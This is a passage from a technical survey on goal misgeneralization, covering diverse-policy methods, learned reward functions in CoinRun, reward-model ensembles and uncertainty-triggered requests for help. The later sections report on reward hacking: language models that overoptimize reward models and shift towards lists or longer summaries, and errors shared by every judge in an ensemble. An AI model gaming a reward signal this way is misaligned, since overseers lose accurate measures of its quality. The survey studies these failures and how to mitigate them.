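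Policy 1 gets only the task reward, and its return is the estimate of v\*. For every other policy, the weight on the task reward increases when the return is below α v\* and decreases when it is above. Zahavy and colleagues found this easier to control than a fixed weight, where results tended to jump from no diversity to poor performance as the weight was changed. A variant multiplies the bonus by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the closest policy. The bonus is zero at distance ℓ₀, so the user can choose how different the policies should be by setting ℓ₀.

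With α = 0.9, DOMiNO found ten policies for a simulated two-legged walker that was rewarded for standing. Some stood on both legs and some on one, with the other leg lifted forwards or backwards. Others spread their legs or stamped.

### One policy after another

DIAYN, SMERL and DOMiNO train all their policies at once. Reward-switching policy optimization (RSPO) instead trains each policy to differ from the finished ones, much as D-BAT does for classifiers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, write the problem for policy k as

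maximize J(πₖ), subject to D(πₖ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy j,

where J is the return. D is the average, over policy k's own episodes, of −Σ ln πⱼ(a|s). It is large when the earlier policy would have been unlikely to take the same actions.

Suppose policy 1 takes the upper route. In the cells it visits, it chooses its preferred action 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, and in all other cells it acts uniformly at random. An episode on the upper route scores 4 × −ln 0.97 = 0.12. On the lower route, the first step scores −ln 0.01 = 4.61 and the next three score −ln 0.25 = 1.39 each, for a total of 8.76. With a threshold of 5, RSPO accepts the lower-route episode and rejects the upper-route one.

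The policy gets the task reward for accepted episodes. For rejected episodes, it gets only a bonus for taking actions that the earlier policies would not. This bonus can favor trivial changes of action, so the harder experiments add a second bonus for reaching states where a model trained on an earlier policy's experience predicts the reward badly.

In a game with four targets, RSPO found a policy for each target within four rounds. In Monster-Hunt, a two-player game, a player gets a reward of 2 for eating an apple. If the players meet the monster together, each gets 5, but a player who meets it alone loses 2. Restarting an ordinary policy gradient method produced only policies that ate apples. Over 20 rounds, RSPO found some policies that ate apples, some in which the pair waited for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and some in which the pair chased it.

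Each of these strategies only has to be a local optimum, which no small change to the policy improves. Their returns aren't all similar, so they don't form a near-optimal set. Zhou and colleagues chose not to constrain returns because stable strategies in multiplayer games can have very different payoffs, and a constraint might exclude some of them.

### The best policy of each type

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation and needs no gradients. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user first chooses a few dimensions of behavior and divides them into cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

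1. Generate some random policies, and measure each one's performance and behavior.
2. Put each policy in the cell that matches its behavior. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
3. Pick a stored policy at random, alter it slightly, and test the result.
4. Store the new policy if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Then return to step 3.

The result depends on which dimensions the user chooses. If the dimension is the share of time spent in the top row, the upper route scores 3/5 and the lower route 1/5, so the map can keep both. If it is the number of steps, both routes score 4, so the map keeps only one. Mouret and Clune point out that some cells may stay empty, either because no policy has that behavior or because the search failed to find one. A filled cell may also hold a poor policy, since the policy only has to be the best found for that cell.

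*AutoQD* (2025) replaces hand-picked dimensions with descriptions of behavior based on occupancy. This helps when nobody knows which differences to look for.

### How the policies fared when the environment changed

The main test of SMERL used three simulated robots and three kinds of change to the environment: an obstacle, a force on one joint, and temporary motor failure. Kumar and colleagues trained five policies per robot in the unchanged environment. In each changed environment, they tried every policy once and kept the one with the highest return. On all three robots, this method was at least as robust as ordinary training with one policy or with five. Under the largest changes, every method failed on most tests.

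The returns of the individual policies show why a choice of policies helps. In one task, a simulated cheetah has to reach a point 3 units away. At each of 500 steps it loses reward equal to its distance from that point, so standing still would score −1,500. The table shows the five policies from one training run as the force on a joint increases:

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
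|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Training return was a poor guide to which policy would perform well at these forces. Policy 5 was the best in training but only fourth at a force of 300, where policy 1 lost about half as much. At a force of 500, the best was policy 3, which had been the worst in training.

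The tolerance ε was 10% of the standard run's return. If that return was close to policy 5's, the limit was about −80, and policies 1, 2 and 3 fell below it. This can happen because SMERL removes the bonus below the limit but doesn't force a policy back above it. Policy 3's −133 may be partly noise, since it scored −88 at a small force of 100. In the tests with obstacles instead of forces, policy 5 was the best at every height, so the alternatives didn't help.

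Zahavy and colleagues tested DOMiNO in a similar way, training ten policies to make the walker stand or walk and then changing the robot or its physics. They tried all ten, kept the best, and measured its reward over 40 more episodes, repeating the experiment with 20 seeds. The chosen policy earned about as much reward as a single policy from ordinary training after small changes, and 1.5 to 2 times as much after large ones. Its reward still fell as the changes grew.

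They also trained ten policies with no diversity bonus. These did about as well as one, which suggested to them that training had found the same policy ten times. But in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, five policies trained without a bonus beat one on eight of their nine combinations of robot and change. New seeds or labels sometimes produce useful variety, but a diversity bonus does so more reliably.

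*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) also used MAP-Elites, giving a physical six-legged robot a map of gaits sorted by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. After damage, the robot tried promising gaits from the map until one worked well enough. This typically took eight trials and about a minute across four kinds of damage.

In all these tests the task stayed the same, and the robots could measure how well they were doing it. Kumar and colleagues define the changes that SMERL should handle by two conditions. The best policy for the new environment must earn a return within ε of the best possible in the old one, and it must follow the same trajectories in both. A fallen tree across one of two good paths meets both conditions, but a change that separates two goals generally doesn't.

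### A coin on the exit

Suppose the grid also has a dead-end cell to the left of the start. In every training level, a coin lies on the exit, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching that cell. "Get the coin" and "reach the exit" are now completely correlated. There are two routes and two goals, which gives four policies:

| Policy | Coin on the exit (training) | Coin in the dead end |
|---|---|---|
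| Coin seeker, upper route | upper route to the exit | goes to the dead end |
| Coin seeker, lower route | lower route to the exit | goes to the dead end |
| Exit seeker, upper route | upper route to the exit | upper route to the exit |
| Exit seeker, lower route | lower route to the exit | lower route to the exit |

In training, DOMiNO's squared distance is 0.24 for all four pairs of policies that take different routes, although two of the pairs share a goal and two don't. The coin seeker and the exit seeker that both take the upper route have a distance of zero, even though their goals differ.

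No other measure does better if it uses only training states. Such a measure depends only on what the policies do in those states, so its value can't change when one policy is replaced by another that acts identically there. An exit seeker can be replaced by a coin seeker in this way. The same argument applies to DIAYN's discriminator, RSPO's likelihoods and any behavior dimension in MAP-Elites. A return constraint doesn't help either, because both goals earn the full reward. Training more policies only adds more routes.

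Occupancy has the same limit. Zahavy and colleagues note that it determines a policy in the states the policy visits. *AutoQD* calls occupancy a complete characterization of behavior under standard assumptions, but this can hold only if the policy reaches every state. In the grid, the states that matter are the ones with the coin in the dead end, and no training episode reaches them.

Separating the goals therefore requires levels where the coin and the exit are in different places. These levels don't need rewards, just as DivDis and D-BAT don't need labels for their extra pictures. Suppose the policies also spend five time steps in a level with the coin in the dead end, and the coin seeker stays in place after reaching the coin. It spends 1/5 of its time at the start and 4/5 in the dead end. Its squared distance from an exit seeker is (4/5)² + 4 × (1/5)² = 0.8, compared with 0.24 for two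 exit seekers on different routes. A diversity bonus measured in this level would therefore reward policies more for pursuing different goals than for taking different routes to the exit.

However, a policy that stands still whenever the coin is not on the exit also has a squared distance of 0.8 from an exit seeker. It earns full reward in training, and standing still in the new level isn't penalized because that level has no reward. Unrewarded levels make it possible to find the coin seeker, but the network's inductive bias still has to favor it over policies like this one. Armstrong and colleagues took this approach by using ACE on CoinRun levels without reward.

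### Recent work on sets of policies

Several recent methods look for different solutions under one reward. *Trajectory First* (2025) builds on DOMiNO's constrained problem. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) starts from clusters of human demonstrations and looks for several highly successful ways to do the same robot task. It finds that simply adding a diversity bonus to the task reward makes the two conflict. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spreads an agent's visits over many rewarded states, which are the "goals" in its title. It varies outcomes without changing the reward function, so it is less close to the problem of the coin than its title suggests.

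*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trains policies to imitate the same expert data and checks that their observable behavior is identical, so they differ only internally. This is nearly the reverse of a diverse set. A policy that seeks a coin and one that seeks an exit would both qualify if they took the same route. Ensembles of the paper's policies can do better than individual ones when the environment changes, which suggests that the policies then behave differently from one another.

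Differences between near-optimal policies can be hard to detect even in states that training reaches. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) construct an environment with *M* branches in which every action earns the same reward. Each of *M* policies acts unusually on one branch of its own. An auditor who inspects a policy's action in *n* states identifies the policy with probability at most (n + 1)/M. With 1,000 branches, a 90% chance of success takes at least 899 inspections. Shihab and colleagues stress that this is a worst case, and that auditing can be easy when each inspection reveals a lot about the policy.

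Much of the recent work on language models responds to "diversity collapse". Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but can make it less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes. The remedies discussed here vary how the model solves a problem, since they still reward every attempt for the same correct answer.

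*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies DIAYN's idea directly. It puts a strategy number from 1 to 5 in the prompt and rewards the model for writing text that is more likely under that number than on average across all five. On grade-school mathematics, this raised Qwen 2.5–7B's rate of solving a problem within several attempts by 7.0% over the original model, compared with 3.8% for training on correctness alone. For Llama 3.1–8B, the gains were 3.6% and 2.8%. A smaller model that had already had more specialized training got 9.8% worse with UpSkill and 5.2% better with training on correctness alone.

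In a simple arithmetic game, the five strategies together solved 89.7% of problems, but a single attempt succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Ordinary training reached 79.3% on both measures. The strategies complemented each other, but most were far from optimal on their own, and this version had no return threshold like SMERL's to prevent that.

*ROAM-GRPO* (2026) warns that different strategy labels may lead to answers that differ only in phrasing and formatting. It instead shows the model a typical solution and asks for a distinct approach to the same problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examines the same problem in how researchers measure diversity. Current training rewards often use likelihood, word overlap or distance between numerical representations of the text, and a reworded solution can score well on these without using a new method.

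## Finding several reward functions that explain the same training

Researchers can train diverse reward predictors instead of diverse policies. A reward predictor estimates the reward from the agent's situation. Several predictors can give the same estimates on every training episode but different estimates on a level where the coin is not on the exit. Researchers can then train an agent on one predictor's estimates or on the average of all the predictors' estimates.

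Searching for diverse reward functions avoids a problem with diverse policies, which may differ only in whether they take the upper or lower route to the exit. Both routes earn the same reward, so they count as one hypothesis. The search also becomes a classification problem ("does this image earn a reward?"), so methods such as D-BAT and ACE apply with little change.

### What behavior and rewards leave open

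Suppose an agent in room A can wait or press a button. Half the time, the button opens a door, the agent moves to room B and the episode ends. Otherwise the agent stays in room A. Waiting earns nothing. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Result of a press | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches room B | 1 | 0 |
| The agent stays in room A | 0 | 1 |

A press earns an average reward of 0.5 under both functions, so each policy has the same expected return under one as under the other, and the best policy under both is to keep pressing. Someone who watches an expert press the button, however many times, can't tell which function the expert is maximizing. But if the button is repaired so that it always works, a press earns 1 under function 1 and 0 under function 2.

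Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable if several functions fit even unlimited data. They prove that when the effects of an action change, as with the repaired button, a function that fits the old behavior can give that action any expected reward at all. (This requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads, as they do here.)

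Recording the rewards solves the button problem, because an episode that ends after one press earns 1 under function 1 and 0 under function 2. But suppose room B always contains both a coin and an exit. A reward function must also assign a value to a room with only a coin, and if no training episode includes such a room, any value fits the recorded rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even the exact return of every possible episode doesn't determine the rewards for steps that training cannot reach. (Returns also can't rule out "potential shaping", which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which policies are best.) *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for learning rewards from behavior when states can be continuous. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" differ only in levels that training never reaches, where the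 learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at Aligned AI, tried this approach on CoinRun. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. Their ACE agent then went through these steps:

1. Collect images from the training levels, with labels for whether they brought a reward. Each input combines two successive frames, because the character has momentum, and a gray bar that encodes the action.
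2. Explore 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mainly right, and save images from the first 50 steps. The agent receives no reward here.
3. Use ACE to produce two reward functions that fit the labeled images but differ on the new ones.
4. Show a person one high-scoring picture for each function and ask which picture shows the right goal.
5. Train the agent for 100,000 steps in the altered levels, using the chosen function's estimates as the reward.

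One function corresponded to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" agent skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two. The scripted baseline just moved right, sometimes jumping. The table shows how often each agent got a randomly placed coin:

| Agent | Levels with coin collected | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted baseline | 55.5% | – |
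| Standard agent | 59.1% | 3.6 points |
| Average of both rewards | 65.4% | 9.9 points |
| Coin reward, after the human choice | 71.7% | 16.2 points |

In one level, the ACE agent went back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall. This behavior is clearer evidence than the success rates that the two agents have different goals, because an agent running to the right often collects the coin by accident.

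Averaging the reward functions worked fairly well here, but it can fail when the rewards conflict. If one function gives +1 for going left and −1 for going right, and another does the reverse, their average is 0 in both directions. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary policy-gradient training then gets no learning signal.

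### Does this solve goal misgeneralization?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the problem is solvable and that ACE solves the CoinRun version. But their best agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, compared with 40.9% for the standard agent, so it reduced misses by only about 31%.

The paper also describes a "more than four-fold improvement", a ratio of gains over the scripted baseline that depends heavily on the baseline chosen. With a baseline of 50%, the same two agents would have gains of 21.7 and 9.1 points, a ratio of only 2.4. The standard agent's score also differs considerably from the one Langosco and colleagues reported. According to a footnote, one of those researchers confirmed that their study used a different baseline but considered the new scoring reasonable.

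Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had also trained in the altered levels. The extra 100,000 steps were only 0.05% of the original training, so general practice probably explains little of the gain. The study didn't check this with a control agent given the same extra steps and the "go right" reward. It also didn't train an agent on the true reward in the altered levels. Such an agent would have shown how many of the remaining coins a capable agent could reach.

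Other researchers could not have repeated the experiment from the paper alone, because ACE was proprietary and the paper gives neither its loss nor the network that predicted rewards. Daniels and colleagues published a loss for ACE in 2025. The paper also doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs.

The most serious limitation is that the experimenters knew both hypotheses beforehand. They moved the coin, which separated those two goals, and then looked for two reward functions in a single game. The training levels also fit the goal "go to the wall at the end", but moving the coin does not separate this goal from "go right". If the intended goal had been to reach the wall, choosing either picture might not have selected it.

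*Learning Transferable Sub-Goals by Hypothesizing Generalizing Features* tested D-BAT in a less controlled setting, the many-roomed video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers trained an ensemble of classifiers to recognize a sub-goal in the first room, which has three ladders. They also used unlabeled images from two other rooms, only one of which had a ladder. On an image not seen in training, one classifier relied on the ladder and the player, and another relied mainly on the lava below the floor. A classifier that relies on the lava would still identify the sub-goal in that image, but it would fail at a ladder with no lava nearby.

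Each classifier then serves as a reward function for its own policy, and a higher-level policy learns which of these earns the most reward in the game. A human no longer has to choose, but the method requires rewards in the new rooms, and ACE had no rewards in the altered levels.

### Reward models for language models

Language models raise the same problem when developers train them with a reward model, a network that scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. It usually assumes that people prefer response y₂ to y₁ for a prompt x with probability

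σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where r is the score and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero, because otherwise the lowest or median score among several reward models would be meaningless.

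The penalty doesn't determine how to score responses unlike those in the training pairs. A language model trained to raise its score moves towards such responses, and past some point their quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. A reward model ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Its members usually differ only in their random seeds, and nothing in the loss encourages them to differ further.

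Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgment and trained five smaller ones on its preferences. The five differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The researchers combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for variance.

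When used to select the best of up to 12,500 responses, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong. With those wrong labels, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over single models. In reinforcement learning, the two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model to prevent overoptimization.

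Eisenstein and colleagues found more shared errors in reward models trained on human preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely varied across these models. But in summarization and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, and they tended to overrate each other's choices.

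This made varying the pretraining seed more useful than varying the fine-tuning seed. On a summarization task, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary outputs from the same language model. The selected summaries scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected them, 87.3% when an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds did, and 90% when an ensemble with different pretraining seeds did.

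Even reward models pretrained with different seeds shared important errors. In dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes favorably, so the ensemble did too. Similarly, the members of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues' ensembles all used the same simple feature.

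More recent work still often uses the less diverse kind of ensemble. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measures uncertainty as the variance among ten reward heads, which have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total and share one language model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) compares its method with an average of five reward models that start from the same pretrained network.

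Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by every evaluator in an ensemble cannot be detected from their scores alone. If five judges all give an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge has overrated it by 3. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases, so detecting the error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

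They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. For J judges with equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ between them, the answer is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Four real judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. (The researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and they show that noise in such a judge looks like shared error, so the true figure may be higher.)

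In a test on grade-school mathematics, none of the five more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

### Training on levels where the goals differ

Developers may not need several reward functions if they can reward an agent in levels where the proxy and the true goal conflict, but such levels may be rare.

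Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this using a measure called regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. If few levels have a moved coin, an agent that always runs right has little regret on average. But an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would pick only those with a moved coin.

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest regret against such an adversary. The researchers prove that if a policy sees the whole level and its regret is within ε of that minimum, its return for the true goal is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The guarantee holds even if distinguishing levels are very rare in the original training mix.

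The experiments used three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from other goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training on random levels needed about 10% of these levels to learn the intended goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world.

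The regret-based methods kept a collection of high-regret levels and trained on them repeatedly. In the corner world, all of these methods learned the intended goal at a 1% share. The strongest, ACCEL, also made small changes to collected levels. When it could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three worlds at every positive share tested.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so ACCEL has to estimate it from the highest return so far on that level. An agent that has never done well on a level then appears to have little regret there. In the key world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. The methods also failed when there were no distinguishing levels, unless ACCEL's changes could create some.

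Another way to find useful levels is to choose them before training. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, select environments that rule out different reward functions. In one pair of grids with the same two kinds of cell, every reward function that fits the first layout also fits the second, but some that fit the second don't fit the first. Teaching in the first layout is therefore enough for both, while teaching only in the second leaves some ambiguity. On a set of six-by-six grids, the rewards learned from their selection had zero regret on new layouts, while feedback spread evenly over the layouts left substantial regret.

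Both approaches need reliable information about the true goal in the selected levels. Larian and colleagues assume a teacher who knows the true reward function, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy and receive the correct reward there. Neither approach requires knowing the proxy in advance. ACE needed only unrewarded images from the altered levels and one human choice, which helps when rewards in unusual situations are hard to obtain or unreliable. But if a game's program always gives the correct reward, training on the rare levels is more direct, and nobody has to recognize the right goal from a picture.

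## Choosing among the hypotheses and acting when they disagree

Once training has produced several hypotheses, someone has to choose one or decide what a system should do until one is chosen. In CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose between two pictures. The second stage of DivDis uses a few new labels to select a hypothesis.

### Labeling the pictures that separate the heads

The selection stage starts when the heads have finished training:

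1. For each unlabeled picture, add up the differences between the heads' predictions over every pair of heads.
2. Ask a person to label the *m* pictures with the largest totals.
3. Keep the head that gets the most of these pictures right.

If one head perfectly identifies the animal and the other the background, one labeled picture of a cow on sand is enough to choose between them. Real heads make mistakes, so Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most of their experiments. On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, labeling just the top-ranked picture was enough, and so was labeling 32 randomly chosen ones. Random selection takes more labels because the heads agree on many of the pictures, but people can do the labeling before training ends.

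The researchers gave DivDis and two other methods between 4 and 128 labeled pictures from the new setting, using the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. One of the other methods added the pictures to an ordinary network's training data. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on them. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128. The comparison favors DivDis somewhat, because it had also trained on unlabeled pictures from the new setting. DivDis also used its labels only to choose between two finished classifiers, which is easier than training with them.

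Lee and colleagues also derive a number of labels that is enough to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ².

Here N is the number of heads and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second-best. With two heads and Δ = 0.5, a 95% chance of choosing the best head takes 36 labels. Increasing the number of heads to 20 raises this only to 54, but with two heads and Δ = 0.1 it takes 877. When Δ is small, though, choosing the second-best head does little harm. The formula applies to randomly chosen pictures, so it doesn't account for the labels saved by ranking them.

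If no new labels are available, a person can inspect Grad-CAM maps of the training pictures. The maps for one DivDis head highlight the digit and those for the other highlight the vehicle, so someone who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle can choose the second head. Lee and colleagues suggest that a program could do this by comparing the maps with existing outlines of objects. The maps are most useful when the two features are in different parts of the picture. A map that highlights a yellow gem doesn't show whether the model uses its color or its shape.

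### Halving the set with each label

The ranking step is a form of query by committee, which Nguyen and colleagues trace to a 1992 paper by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky. Several models that fit the same labels make predictions on unlabeled examples, and a person labels the examples on which the predictions are most divided. DivDis first trains the models to disagree, whereas most such methods select inputs on which the models happen to disagree.

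Suppose there are eight hypotheses, and four of them label a picture "cow" while the other four label it "camel". Whichever label is correct, it rules out four hypotheses. If a second picture splits the remaining four evenly and a third splits the last two, three labels leave a single hypothesis. If each picture instead separates only one hypothesis from all the others, finding the right one can take seven labels.

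*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) therefore chooses the example that splits the hypotheses most evenly. If every split is even, the number of labels needed is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses, or about 20 for a million. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no method using yes-or-no answers can guarantee success with fewer.

Halving the set does not reduce the number of labels needed, however, if the set contains every possible list of answers. Three new pictures allow 2³ = 8 lists, and finding the correct one requires labeling all three. A label is informative about other pictures only if the remaining hypotheses connect them, as the animal rule connects all pictures of cows.

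REALITrees, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, uses every near-optimal decision tree as its committee. It starts with 20 labeled examples, lists the trees, and selects for labeling the example on which their weighted vote is most divided. It then lists the trees again using the new label. On 20 real datasets, the median number of labels it needed to reach 70%, 80% or 90% of the possible accuracy gain was less than half that of random selection. Random forest committees, whose trees differ because each is trained on a random part of the data, sometimes needed more than twice as many labels as random selection. The examples to be labeled and the test examples came from the same source, so these results show that the method reduces labeling but provide little evidence that it can separate a proxy from the intended feature.

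### Reweighting instead of choosing

Keeping only one head is risky when there are few labels, because one mistaken label can eliminate the right head. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and change how much each one counts. Their method, HyRe, gives head *k* the weight

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lₖ is the number of labeled examples that head *k* gets wrong. If three heads make 0, 1 and 3 errors on five examples, their weights are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The prediction is the weighted average of the heads' outputs.

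The researchers mainly used HyRe to adapt reward models to particular users or tasks. They attached 100 heads to a reward model with two billion parameters, which made it only 0.03% larger. The training loss has no diversity term, but each head's output includes that of a fixed random network, which helps to keep the heads different. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a suite of 27 preference datasets, for two versions of the reward model:

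| Method | GRM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| All heads weighted equally | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| HyRe, 1 example per dataset | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| HyRe, 5 examples per dataset | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| HyRe, 10 examples per dataset | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| Best head, chosen with perfect information | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Five examples raised the first model's accuracy by 1.9 points over the original, but the second model's by only 0.1. The last row shows that the sets contained better heads than HyRe could identify from ten examples. Reweighting also helped on tumor images from a new hospital but brought no further improvement on four other datasets with natural distribution shifts.

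### Acting before anyone has chosen

Sometimes a system has to decide what to do before it can get a label. When its hypotheses disagree, it can decline to act, ask a person, or take an action acceptable under all of them. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Reaching around the vase is acceptable in all three cases, though it may take longer. If the robot can't reach around it, it should stop or ask.

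One way to find such an action is to compute each action's lowest reward under any hypothesis and choose the action whose lowest reward is highest. Suppose one action earns 10 under one hypothesis and −5 under another, while a safer action earns 1 under both. This rule selects the safer action, whereas averaging the rewards, as one of the CoinRun agents did, selects the first (2.5 against 1).

A system that acts only when all its heads agree will stop or ask for help far too often if the heads are too diverse. If each of ten heads independently differs from the consensus prediction on 5% of ordinary inputs, at least one will differ on about 40% of them.

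Plaut and coworkers proved that asking for help can work even when some mistakes are irreparable. Their agent asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Over time it performs nearly as well as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. In a second result, a safe fallback that always earns zero reward replaces the mentor. Both results assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, and that what it has learned carries over to similar situations. A moved coin is a difficult case for this assumption because it changes only a few pixels but can change which action is right.

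Stopping doesn't always make a model much less helpful. Plaut also reports a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. Telling the models to quit in certain risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The test didn't include a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what made the difference.

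### When every member uses the same proxy

Disagreement can warn of an error only if the models don't all make the same one. Suppose five classifiers all use the background, and each gives a cow on sand a 99% probability of being a camel. Their average is also 99% and their disagreement is zero, so neither number would trigger a request for help, even though all five classifiers are wrong. D-BAT's training makes such agreement less likely on unfamiliar inputs, but training with different seeds does not.

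The same failure affects the choice of examples to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier that has learned a proxy can be confidently wrong about the examples that would correct it. A method that selects only examples the classifier is uncertain about will tend to skip these and choose others from which the classifier learns little.

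They propose averaging the uncertainty over each source of data, such as a camera or a hospital, and taking labels from the most uncertain sources. One test used 4,000 colored digits from four sources. The relation between color and label was reversed in one source, which held 10% of the images. The table shows the average number of labels needed to reach three levels of worst-group accuracy:

| How the method chose images | 60% | 70% | 80% |
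|---|---|---|---|
| From the most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Equally from every source | 257 | 360 | not reached |
| Most uncertain individual images | 350 | 736 | not reached |
| At random | not reached | not reached | not reached |

Choosing individual images by uncertainty was still better than choosing at random, so the proxy did not hide all the useful examples. The advantage of using sources shrank when the researchers mixed the two kinds of images within each source.

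Warnings based on uncertainty have a mixed record for agents. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tested ensembles in CoinRun, where the danger was falling into lava and the coin stayed in its usual place. When the ensemble chose the actions, it did not do significantly better on average than a single agent. In a separate test, the agent called for help based on the mean and spread of five agents' value estimates, and the ensemble's uncertainty helped predict accidents.

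Trinh and Nguyen placed the coin in random locations and tested an agent that could hand control to an expert when it was unsure which action to take. The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better.

To find out whether better timing was possible, they trained two policies in the altered levels to decide when to ask. One received the raw images and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal features and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, having learned to ask near ledges. The images contained the information needed to time the requests well, but the agent's features apparently did not, so adding more heads to those features would probably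 not have helped.

In a 2026 follow-up that Plaut describes, the expert kept control for the rest of the level. An ensemble-based detector did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask the expert. The two best methods were to ask when the agent's preferred action had a low probability and to ask with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut points out that the second method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, asking after the agent reached it would be too late.

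### When the right hypothesis is missing

Selection can't recover a hypothesis that isn't in the set, which is why applying DivDis's selection stage to an ordinary ensemble barely helped on Waterbirds. Reweighting has a similar limit, because if every classifier uses the background, any weighted average of them does too.

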